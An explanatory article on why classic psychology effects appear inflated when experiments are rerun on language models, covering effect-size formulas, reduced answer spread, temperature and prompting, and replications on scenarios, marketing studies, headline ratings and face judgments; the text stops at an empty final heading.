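# Why classic psychology effects come out exaggerated in language models

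## How a psychology effect is measured in people and in a model

Large language models generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given them experiments that psychologists designed for people, such as moral dilemmas, gambles worded as gains or as losses, ratings of strangers' faces, and quizzes in which everyone else in the room gives the wrong answer. In many of these experiments, the model's answers move in the same direction as people's, and the effect looks bigger. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published experiments on three models in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* and found effects roughly two to three times the human size, measured by Fisher's z, a rescaled form of the correlation coefficient.

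*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes two reasons researchers rerun human experiments on models. Some want to know whether a model can replace human participants, while others want to learn about the model itself and use the human result for comparison. For researchers replacing participants, an exaggerated effect is a measurement error. For those studying the model, it may look like a finding, but it is often premature to conclude, for example, that the model is more easily swayed than people. An effect size is a difference divided by a measure of variation, so a model can produce a larger one without being more easily swayed if its answers vary less.

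### The experiment and its formulas

The simplest psychology experiment splits participants at random into two groups and changes one thing between them. Half of them might read a favourable news item about a policy and then rate the policy from 1 to 7, while the other half rate it without reading anything. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write the hypothesis behind such a design as

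E[Y | S = s₁] > E[Y | S = s₂]

where Y is the answer, S is the text that the participant sees, and E stands for the average over the population. In the example, people who see the news item should give higher ratings on average than people who do not.

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's, M₁ − M₂, in points on the scale. It is easy to understand and hard to compare across studies, since half a point on a seven-point scale has no obvious relation to half a second of reaction time. Psychologists therefore divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average of their own group. The result is Cohen's d:

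d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants, and s combines the two standard deviations into a single measure of spread. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen warned against applying these labels rigidly, and Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, cites aspirin research in which a correlation of about 0.03 corresponded to thousands of prevented deaths.

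Many papers report the correlation r instead, which here relates the group a participant belongs to (0 or 1) to the answer that participant gives. Ignoring its sign, r runs from 0, where the groups do not differ on average, to 1, where the group fixes the answer completely. When the two groups are equal in size,

r = d / √(d² + 4)

When the groups are unequal, the 4 in the formula for converting r to d becomes 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of participants in one group. In Metsämuuronen's example, an r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.52 with equal groups, but to a d of 1.18 when one group holds 95 percent of the participants. A comparison between a balanced model sample and an unbalanced human one can therefore be wrong solely because of how r was converted to d.

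Because r cannot exceed 1, strong correlations crowd together near the top of the scale, which makes them awkward to average across studies. Fisher's z stretches that end out again:

z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ]

With groups of equal size, this gives z = arsinh(d/2), where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. For small effects z is almost exactly half of d, and for large effects it grows more slowly than d.

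### Drawing a sample from a model

The kind of model sampled matters. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. Chat training then turns it into an assistant. This training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge replies and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Some models, called reasoning models, receive additional training to work through a problem in text before they answer.

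Each stage can change how a model behaves in an experiment. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, cite evidence that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's output. Chat training can also help, since *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) names instruction tuning as a key factor in whether a model reproduces the human test results across nine laboratory experiments from operations management. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than human participants do. Stronger reasoning could therefore make a human bias smaller in a model.

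At each step, a model scores every possible next word or word fragment. The software converts these scores into probabilities and picks one option at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is by making each option's probability proportional to exp(score/T). At temperature 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Near 0, the software almost always picks the top-scoring option. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) ran ten models at temperature 1.0 so that the answers would vary.

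The researcher then sends the model the same questionnaire in many separate calls, with no memory carried between them, and records each reply as if it came from a different participant. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, also changed the participant's surname and title from call to call. They point out that when the answer is a choice from a fixed list, a researcher can use the model's probability for each option instead of making repeated calls, since those probabilities are the shares that infinitely many calls would produce. All the replies to one fixed prompt are therefore draws from a single probability distribution.

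Persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a described person, is the usual way to add variety. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) wrote a persona from 14 demographic facts for each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered for each persona thirty times at temperature 1.0. Even when the questions were put in separate calls, the simulated answers kept on average only about 24 percent of the standard deviation among the real respondents. On eight of the 27 questions, all the simulated respondents gave the same answer. In a two-condition experiment, that would leave d undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the standard deviation, which would be zero. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) has missing effect sizes where a model kept giving one supposedly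 correct response.

Separate calls to a model are independent only in the sense that one random draw does not influence the next. A hundred calls with one prompt are closer to one respondent measured a hundred times than to a hundred people with different histories. Researchers who study people allow for such repeated measurements. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in text from language models, each participant gave five ratings, and the plan for the sample size did not count them as five independent observations.

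Calls to a model are cheap, so the temptation to read too much into a large sample is greater than with people. The standard error of an average is s/√n, so ten thousand calls give a very precise estimate of one model's average answer to one prompt. The narrow margin of error doesn't account for how that average may change with another wording or a later version of the model. Giving the model different personas helps somewhat, but the same network still produces every answer.

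### Answering, acting and predicting

Studies that report "the model's" effect often differ in the task they give the model. It may be asked to answer as itself, play a person, or predict what people would say.

Aher and colleagues illustrate the difference between answering a question and playing a person who answers it with garden path sentences, which are grammatical but look wrong on a first reading ("The old man the boat"). One prompt asks the model to classify a sentence as a garden path or a normal one. Another says that a Ms. Olson judged whether the sentence was grammatical, and the model fills in her answer. A model that classifies well should get the sentence right, while a model that simulates Ms. Olson well should often get it wrong. However, a model asked to play a person may still give its own answer. When Aher and colleagues had models play participants who estimate obscure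 quantities, such as the melting temperature of aluminium, most of the people simulated by some recent models gave the exact figure.

Models can also be asked to predict human behavior instead of answering for themselves. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) collected decisions from 1,648 people through a chatbot. They then gave models a person's demographic details and the preceding conversation, and asked which option that person had chosen. A model can do this well whether or not its own answers would show the bias. In one task from *Automated Social Science* (2024), the model reads a description of an experiment and estimates the size of the effect, without any real or simulated participants.

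Many studies don't clearly distinguish between asking a model to play a person and asking it to predict what that person would do. Hullman and colleagues describe a common method in which the researcher gives the model a set of background characteristics and asks it to predict how that type of person would respond. The choice of task affects how much the answers vary. Suppose 70 percent of people who fit a certain description would choose option A. A model playing these people should choose A in about 70 of 100 calls, but a model predicting their choices should answer A every time, because A is the best single guess. Similarly, the best guess for a rating is the average for that description, and averages vary less than the individual answers behind them. Even if the model understood people perfectly, its predictions would therefore have too little spread, and any d computed from them would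 tend to be too large.

### The same d from different causes

Write D for the raw difference and s for the spread. Since d = D/s in both samples, the ratio of the model's effect size to the human one splits into two factors:

d(model) / d(people) = [ D(model) / D(people) ] × [ s(people) / s(model) ]

The second factor is upside down relative to the first. If the model's spread is half the human spread, d doubles.

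Suppose people in two conditions average 4.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Model A gives the same averages, but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4. Model B's answers vary as much as people's, but the difference between its two averages is about three times as large.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in the two conditions | 4.0 and 4.5 | 4.0 and 4.5 | 4.0 and 5.56 |
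| Raw difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| Standard deviation | 1.25 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Cohen's d | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Correlation r | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fisher's z | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Model A's effect size is 3.125 times the human one (1.25/0.4), and its Fisher's z is almost three times as large, although the manipulation moves the model's average exactly as much as the human average. (It is a coincidence that 0.4 and 1.25 swap places between the people and Model A.) Someone who sees only d, r or z cannot tell that Model B overreacts and Model A does not.

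Fisher's z also grows less than d when effects are large. If the human d had been 1.0 and the spread had shrunk by the same factor, d would again be multiplied by 3.125, but z would be multiplied by only about 2.5, from 0.48 to 1.23.

Real models' answers can vary as little as Model A's, or even less. In the Singaporean survey, GPT-5.4 kept 24 percent of the human spread on average. A model with that spread that reproduced the raw difference perfectly would give a d about four times too large. The survey had no experimental conditions, so this only indicates how much reduced spread could inflate d. Ye and colleagues attribute exaggeration in experiments to the same mechanism. On their 25 test effects, the leading general-purpose models missed the human d by between 1.25 and 3.9 on average, and even the lower figure exceeds what Cohen called a large effect. But an error in d can come from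 the raw difference, the spread or both, so these errors alone can't show how much the spread contributes.

One remedy is to divide both raw differences by the human standard deviation. Model A's effect is then 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, the same as in people, while Model B's stays at 1.25. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used this method in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, when they reran two experiments on climate attitudes with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Participants learned how many of their compatriots support climate action, then stated how willing they were to speak up about it. The statistical intervals ruled out an overestimate of the effect on those intentions larger than 0.08 human standard deviations. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's intentions had barely changed and there was little to exaggerate. One of the experiments also measured beliefs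 about what other people think, and there the effect was 0.065 standard deviations in the model and 0.351 in people. So a current model can underreact when its effect isn't divided by its own narrow spread.

Making the spread realistic does not guarantee an accurate difference either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) checked the spread and the difference in the same simulated answers against data from 59,508 participants in 62 countries, and concluded that getting one right does not guarantee getting the other right.

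### What "exaggerated" can mean

"Exaggerated" can mean that the raw difference is larger in the model than in people, as in Model B, which is probably what most readers have in mind when they hear that models are more biased than people. It can also mean that the raw difference is about right but the spread is too small, as in Model A. Or it can mean that the model shows an effect where people show none, in which case the ratio of the model's effect size to the human effect size is useless because the human effect size is close to zero.

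An apparent effect that people lack can also come from either source. With n answers per group, the usual test statistic is d × √(n/2), and a value above about 2 counts as significant. With 100 answers per group, a trivial raw difference of 0.05 points gives a statistic of 0.28 if the spread is 1.25, as in people, but a highly significant 3.5 if the spread is 0.1. Making more calls to the model has a similar result because it increases n. In the two climate experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed effects on intentions of 0.028 and 0.040 human standard deviations, both clearly different from zero, while the human estimates of 0.007 and 0.031 were not. This is weak evidence of a bias that people lack, because the model's effects are tiny and the human studies were too imprecise to exclude effects of that size.

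Choices between two options avoid part of this problem. If a share p of participants picks the first option, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the spread can't shrink unless the share changes. If 60 percent of people choose the safe option under one wording and 40 percent under another, while a model goes from 90 percent to 10, the raw difference is 20 points for people and 80 for the model, regardless of the standard deviation.

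Temperature can still create such a gap. At temperature 1, a model might pick the safe option 55 percent of the time under one wording and 45 percent under the other. At temperature 0.1, the same scores give about 88 and 12 percent, and close to zero they give 100 and 0. The model's underlying leaning doesn't change, so choice shares measured at low temperature are poor evidence that a model has a stronger leaning than people do.

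Shares also cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. If a model already picks the safe option every time under the first wording, it cannot pick it more often under the second. The experiment will then show no effect, or a smaller one than in people, however sensitive the model might be to the wording. Any scale with a limit has this problem. Shao and colleagues ran into it when they simulated five-person discussions in which the members had to pool 30 scattered facts. In the human experiment, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9. Groups simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned 27.24 facts on average without a facilitator, so a facilitator could add at most 2.76.

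## One hundred and fifty-six experiments repeated on three models

Cui and colleagues ran one of the largest replications to test whether models exaggerate psychology effects, and published the final version in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2025. They used scenario experiments, in which participants read about an invented situation and report what they think or would do. One group might read about a manager who apologises for a mistake, and the other about a manager who doesn't. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team first considered having models fill in questionnaires but quickly dropped this. Li Ning, one of the three authors, then reasoned that a model could try scenarios, because human participants don't necessarily have personal experience of them either.

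The team chose 156 experiments published over the previous decade in five leading journals, including *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* and *Academy of Management Journal*. They ran them on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In some trials a model misread a concept familiar to people or gave the same answer on every run, so the researchers adapted some of the materials, added explanations and set constraints meant to simulate a varied population. They analysed the answers much as the original authors had, using the same software where possible.

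An effect counted as replicated if it matched the original in direction and statistical significance, whatever its size. The team scored main effects and interactions separately. A main effect is the difference one factor makes, such as the apology. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, for instance if an apology helps more after a serious mistake than after a trivial one. An earlier preprint, *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, covered only GPT-4 and reported additional figures.

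| | Three models (2025) | GPT-4 alone (2024 preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 156 | 154 |
| Main effects replicated | 73–81% | 76.0% of 618 |
| Interactions replicated | 46–63% | 47.0% of 138 |
| Significant result where the original found none | 68–83% | 71.6% |
| Size of effects | Fisher's z about 2–3 times the human value | 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size |

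The last figure in the table, 19 percent, is the share of GPT-4's 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the original estimate. If GPT-4's answers had followed the same distribution as people's, with equally large samples, the share would have been about 83 percent. It would have been below 95 percent because both estimates carry random error. Most of GPT-4's effects lay above the original study's interval.

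Replication rates fell sharply when an experiment touched on race, gender or ethics. Tsinghua University reports that the models tended to give the ethically safe answer even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms, which Li attributes to safeguards that the companies build in. This tendency can erase some effects, although the same models enlarge most others. For example, if people rate a job applicant lower when the name on the application is a woman's, a model that rates men and women equally shows no effect.

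### Replicating too much

A replication rate of 73 to 81 percent is higher than the rate in some replications with human participants. When the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated published psychology studies with new participants in 2015, only 39 percent replicated. Those were different studies, and scenario experiments may replicate more often. Still, a model that simulated people accurately should fail to reproduce a published effect about as often as a new group of people would.

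GPT-4 matched 76.0 percent of the main effects, but it also produced a significant result for 71.6 percent of the findings where people had shown none. A significant result from GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that people show the effect. Comparing these rates slightly understates how informative GPT-4's results are, because a main effect counted as matched only if it also went in the right direction. But even if only half of GPT-4's significant results on null findings went in the predicted direction, a significant result in that direction would be only about twice as likely when people show the effect as when they don't.

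Some of these null findings probably reflect real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. With 100 participants per group, a study has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.2. In such cases, the effect found with the model does exist. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the 68 to 83 percent, and a researcher who has only the model's answers can't tell which effects are real.

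### The published effects are themselves too large

Cui and colleagues compared the models with published effect sizes, which tend to be too high. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, and in a small study an estimate has to be large to be significant. If the true d is 0.2 and each study has 50 participants per group, an estimate must reach about 0.4 to be significant, and the significant estimates in the expected direction average about 0.5. If journals published only those, the average published effect would be two and a half times the true effect. A model whose effect was twice the published d would then have five times the true effect.

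This can only make the exaggeration worse than it looks. How much worse depends on the sample sizes of the 156 experiments and on how selectively their authors and editors reported results. If the published effects are on average twice the true ones, a model that shows two to three times the published effect shows roughly four to six times the true effect, at least where effects are small.

A better comparison uses human results that nobody selected for being significant. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the people being simulated also took part in five social science experiments, so the human effects were new measurements. When the model knew only each participant's demographic details, it overestimated Cohen's d by a median factor of 8.2. With short persona descriptions the factor was 5.8, and with both an interview and survey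 answers from each participant it was 4.9. Richer descriptions helped, but most of the exaggeration remained. Five experiments are too few to give a reliable typical factor, but these don't support the idea that the exaggeration comes from a poor human baseline.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, assembled a much larger baseline of this kind, an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, writing down their plans before collecting data, so they had less room to pick out favourable results afterwards. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would respond in each condition, and the effects calculated from those responses were consistently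 too large. In a commentary on the paper, Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, says they were too large by a factor of around two.

### Larger differences or smaller spread

Li told Tsinghua University that people get distracted, while a model stays essentially the same however many times researchers call it. He expects this to make differences between groups larger and differences within groups smaller, both of which would inflate the effect size.

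Distraction can reduce the raw difference between conditions in human data, but probably not enough to explain why the models' effects are larger. If 20 percent of participants skip the sentence that differs between the two conditions, the average difference falls by 20 percent. It would halve only if half of them skipped it. Some of the spread in people's answers also reflects real disagreement, which more careful reading wouldn't remove. So the models' larger effects can't simply be treated as the human effects with the noise removed.

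The adapted materials may also have enlarged the effects. Li compared adapting them to dealing with people who skim and miss key information, "so we highlight it". If the highlighted passage was the one that differed between conditions, the models received a stronger version of the experiment than the original participants did. That would increase the raw difference between conditions for a reason that has little to do with how models respond to the original text.

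Reduced spread alone could produce the whole increase. A human correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a d of 0.63, and multiplying the correlation's Fisher's z by 2.5 raises d to 1.71. A model that reproduced the human raw difference would reach that value if its answers had about 37 percent of the human standard deviation. In the Singaporean survey, GPT-5.4's answers had even less spread than that. But a model with the human standard deviation and a raw difference 2.7 times too large would give the same z, so the summary figures from the 156 experiments fit either explanation.

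The null findings narrow this down a little. A small spread can magnify a difference but can't create one. If a model's average answers in two conditions are truly equal, a standard test finds a significant difference about 5 percent of the time, however little the answers vary. For 68 percent of the null findings to come out significant, the model's averages must have really differed in at least two-thirds of them, and for 83 percent, in at least four-fifths. The manipulations therefore moved the models' averages in most cases where the human studies detected no effect.

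Those shifts may have been small. Almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's probabilities slightly, and if the answers barely vary, a slight shift is enough for a statistically significant result.

The answers themselves could settle this question, which the summary figures leave open. The models used the same scales as the original experiments, and psychology articles usually report each group's average and standard deviation. Where they do, a researcher could divide the raw human and model differences by the human standard deviation and see how much of the inflation remains. Experiments with only two answer options would be a useful second check, because the spread there depends entirely on the share of participants choosing each option.

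### The same pattern in marketing studies

Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, ran a similar test on 133 findings from 45 studies in the *Journal of Marketing*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original text, images and videos, and created 19,447 personas whose characteristics matched the samples in the articles. Each simulated study had as many participants as the original.

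Claude reproduced 84 of the 111 main effects (76 percent) but only 6 of the 22 interactions (27 percent). The rate for interactions is low partly because an interaction is a difference between two differences, which takes more data to detect. Reproducing one also requires the model to get the relative size of two effects right, which is harder than getting the direction of one effect right. If a model overreacts so strongly that its answers reach the end of the scale in both cases, an interaction that people show will disappear.

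Yeykelis and colleagues also sorted the findings by the strength of the original evidence. A p value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and a result with a p value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| Original p value | Findings | Matched by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 65 | 54 (83%) |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
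| 0.01 to 0.03 | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Above 0.5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |

In the last two rows, where the original study found nothing, a match means that the model found nothing either. That happened in 10 of 24 cases. In the other 14, or 58 percent, Claude produced a significant effect that people had not shown. The number is small, but the sample sizes matched the originals, so extra calls to the model can't be the reason. (The article describes the effects in Cui and colleagues' preprint as smaller than the originals. The preprint reports the opposite.)

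The authors checked whether Claude was recalling the published results. They asked whether it was familiar with the papers, and it answered no, which is weak evidence because models' answers about their own training data are unreliable. For each of five articles, they also asked ten simulated participants to pick the verbatim passage from four versions, three of them paraphrased. For four of the articles, all ten picked the same wrong version. For the fifth, 30 percent were right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model therefore probably hadn't memorised the wording, but it could still have learned the general finding.

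In one follow-up, the authors varied a study in which people preferred a camera when the advertisement said its maker had developed it with a university. The effect disappeared for personas aged 18 to 22, who generally chose camera B whether or not it had the university label. When the question was about buying a camera for a son or daughter, every persona chose camera B. When a model's answers hardly vary, they can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

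### Three models and one set of headlines

Different models can also give very different effects in the same experiment. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headline, while others also saw an AI-generated label ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemma 2 (about 9 billion parameters) and Meta's very small Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion) then gave ratings for the same combinations of participant, headline and label.

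The authors measured the label's effect with partial η², the share of the variation in ratings that the label accounts for once variation due to the other factors in the analysis is set aside. Because it is a squared measure, it makes differences between models look more dramatic than d does. With two groups of about equal size, the conversion is

d ≈ 2√[ η² / (1 − η²) ]

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.2 |
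|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial η² of showing a label | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Approximate d | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Rating gap between own side's and other side's headlines, in points | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Correlation with people's rating changes | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Llama's partial η² is 56 times the human value, but its d is about eight times the human value, which is still a large exaggeration. GPT-5.2's effect was close to the human one, and Gemma's was smaller. The third row is in rating points, so a narrow spread can't inflate it, and all three models showed a smaller effect than people did on that measure. Llama overreacted to the label, and its ratings didn't depend on whether a headline suited the participant's politics.

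People could have used the labels and still shown a tiny overall effect, because some labels should raise a rating and others should lower it, so the changes partly cancel out in the average. A model that gave higher ratings whenever a label appeared would show a much larger overall effect while making worse use of the label's content. Llama may have partly done this. When Hoq and Weninger compared rating changes across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label, Llama's changes tracked people's less steeply and included a general shift.

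GPT-5.2 matched the human effect well, which is a counterexample to the idea that every model exaggerates every effect. But this result comes from one experiment and one prompt, and the human effect was so small that a model ignoring the labels would have missed it by only about 0.1 in d.

### Good rankings with the wrong sizes

GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the American survey experiments, but its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. The study's 2024 preprint reported a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. In the final version, Ashokkumar and colleagues confirm that the correlation stays high for such experiments. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, points out that published experiments are probably in the training data, which leaves open whether models can handle new designs.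 The results for unpublished experiments partly answer this concern, because GPT-4 can't have memorised results that weren't available, although it may have learned what kinds of manipulation usually work.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with true effects and still be far off in size, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose four messages change an attitude by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 standard deviations, and a model predicts 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The correlation is exactly 1, although every prediction is twice the true value. More generally, the correlation is 1 whenever the predicted effect is a + b × (true effect) and b is positive. A nonzero a would turn a true zero into an apparent effect without changing the correlation.

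Reduced spread can act like the multiplier b. If a model's answers have half the human standard deviation on every question, every d doubles and the order stays the same. If the spread shrinks much more on some questions than on others, the order becomes less accurate too. In the Singaporean survey, GPT-5.4 had no spread on eight of the 27 questions, so the shrinkage was far from uniform. This is another reason to compare raw differences before standardizing them.

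Effects are also easier to rank in some collections of experiments than in others. In a varied archive, a model can do well by distinguishing the kinds of manipulation that have large effects from those that have almost none. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, each comparing many interventions within one large experiment, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower there, about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Interventions aimed at the same outcome often differ only slightly in how well they work, which probably makes them harder to rank.

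The contrast between ranking and size is even sharper in the five experiments in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the versions where the model received more than demographic details, the simulated effects were typically about five to six times too large, yet their correlations with the human effects ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. But with only five effects, a correlation of 0.92 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99, and a single large effect can account for most of the correlation.

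A researcher choosing which of ten messages to test on people may need only a good ranking, but planning the size of that test requires an accurate estimate of the effect. A study with about 100 participants per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.4. If the model has doubled the effect and the true d is 0.2, the chance drops to about 29 percent, and the study needs roughly 400 participants per group to bring it back to 80 percent.

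Halving every prediction wouldn't fix this, because the factor clearly isn't always two. Such scaling also can't correct an effect that goes the wrong way. In the fifth experiment of *AI Simulations*, participants simulated from demographic details showed a significant positive effect (d = 0.23), while those simulated from survey answers showed a significant negative one (d = −0.16).

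## Judgments of faces and the lack of variation between answers

People readily judge from a face alone whether a stranger is competent or trustworthy. They tend to agree with one another, although research has found little or no truth in these judgments. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed that language models which accept images make the same judgments, and much more consistently than people seem to. Their data help distinguish a stronger bias from less variation between answers.

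### Morphed faces and forced choices

The faces came from earlier research in which psychologists collected people's ratings of many faces, worked out which features go with looking competent, and altered computer-generated faces to strengthen or weaken those features. Each starting face became a series from incompetent-looking to competent-looking, with the steps measured in standard deviations (SD) of the features.

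GPT-4o saw two versions of the same face, 2, 4 or 6 SD apart, and had to pick the more competent one in half of the trials and the more incompetent one in the other half. This is a forced-choice task, meaning that "neither" is not an option. Each of the ten starting faces had three pairs, and GPT-4o judged every pair 20 times, for 600 trials. A choice counted as expected if it agreed with how people rate such faces, so guessing would give 50 percent expected choices.

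No people did exactly this task. Lehr and colleagues estimated what they would have chosen from an older study, in which participants rated the same faces one at a time from 1 to 9. The estimate rests on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, which treats the impression a face makes as a random draw around that face's average. In its simplest form,

P(A chosen over B) = Φ[ (M_A − M_B) / (s√2) ]

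where M_A and M_B are the average ratings of the two faces, s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The fraction (M_A − M_B)/s is Cohen's d, so the choice share depends on spread as well as on the difference between the faces.

| Distance between the faces | People (estimated) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
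|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 60.4% | 70.0% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 SD | 63.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| 6 SD | 64.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| All pairs | 62.7% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 89.0% |

(The human figure for 4 SD follows from the other three.) Thurstone's formula converts the overall shares back to a d of about 0.46 for people and 1.65 for GPT-4o, 3.6 times as large. GPT-4o's d is twice the human d for the closest pairs and nearly six times the human d for the most distant pairs. Lehr and colleagues report an odds ratio of 27.6 for the most distant pairs, but this makes the gap look larger because odds grow without limit as a share approaches 100 percent.

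The human estimate of 63 percent may be somewhat low. Someone who sees two faces side by side applies the same standard to both, so it no longer matters whether that person rates harshly or generously. If one person's ratings of the two faces correlate at 0.5 and the estimate ignored this, the human share would be about 68 percent, still far below 88 percent.

The models' advice also favored competent-looking faces. When asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund or who should manage a retirement portfolio, GPT-4o picked the more competent-looking person in 75.2 percent of trials and GPT-5 in 97.0 percent. There are no human figures for these questions, so the results are evidence of a bias but not evidence that it is stronger than in people.

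### How much less noise would be enough

Lehr and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the versions of three starting faces from 1 to 9, fifty times per version. The position of a face in its series explained 81.01 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings and 3.59 percent of the variance in people's. For a straight-line relationship, the explained share is

R² = (b × s_x)² / [ (b × s_x)² + s_e² ]

where b is the slope (how many points the rating rises per step), s_x is the spread of the positions, and s_e is the noise, meaning the variation that position doesn't explain. Rearranged, this becomes

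(b × s_x) / s_e = √[ R² / (1 − R²) ]

The result is 2.07 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for people. Since both rated the same faces, s_x cancels out, and GPT-4o's ratio of slope to noise is about 10.7 times the human one. A model could produce this ratio with the human slope and about 9 percent of the human noise, or with human noise and a slope 10.7 times as steep.

The steeper slope probably doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the scale limits how steep it can be. The steepest possible straight line would run evenly from 1 for the first of seven faces to 9 for the last. The average ratings would then have a standard deviation of 2.67 points, and an R² of 81 percent would imply noise of about 1.3 points. Many different people's ratings of a stranger's competence probably vary more than that, in which case at least part of the difference must come from GPT-4o's steadier answers.

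If the noise in human ratings is random, one rating from GPT-4o follows the facial features as closely as the average rating of about 115 people (the ratio of 10.7, squared) would.

The 3.59 percent probably understates how much faces influence people, because participants often rated the most extreme "competent" faces as less competent than those nearer the middle, and a straight line fits that pattern badly.

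### Three explanations for the face results

Lehr and colleagues call their numbers demonstrations, not precise comparisons, because neither method exactly repeats a human study. They had human data only for judgments of competence. Their prompt also told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, and they want to see whether the effect also appears with other prompts.

Lehr and colleagues offer three explanations for the exaggerated effect. One is that models amplify the biases in their training data, as other researchers have reported. They leave open how much of this amplification would be stronger bias and how much would be less variation between answers, so the explanation mostly restates the finding.

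Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o applies a more uniform rule than people do. It rated the most extreme faces as the most competent, but people often didn't. Some newer models follow a less regular pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the expected face less often at 6 SD than at 4 SD, and so did Gemini in the questions about hiring and investing (88.3 versus 96.1 percent). Lehr and colleagues suggest that models learn the broad trend first and the exceptions later. Even so, all three newer models picked the expected face more often overall than GPT-4o did, though the difference was not statistically significant for Claude.

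Another possible explanation is that people under-report their own bias because they know it looks bad. If so, the models' answers would show human prejudice more clearly than people's own answers do. This fits with the fact that GPT-4o will say which of two strangers is more likely to be a serial killer. But if people just pulled all their ratings towards the middle of the scale, slope and noise would shrink together and R² would stay the same. To explain the results, under-reporting would have to weaken the link between face and rating in particular. Choices that people make in private or under time pressure would test this better than ratings do.

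The uniform rule has the most support, since the scale leaves little room for a difference unless noise is lower. GPT-4o is unlikely to be simply recalling published ratings, because it couldn't identify the faces or their source. It also compared pairs of macaque monkeys, and in 66 percent of trials it judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be the more trustworthy.

### Why repeated answers are so similar

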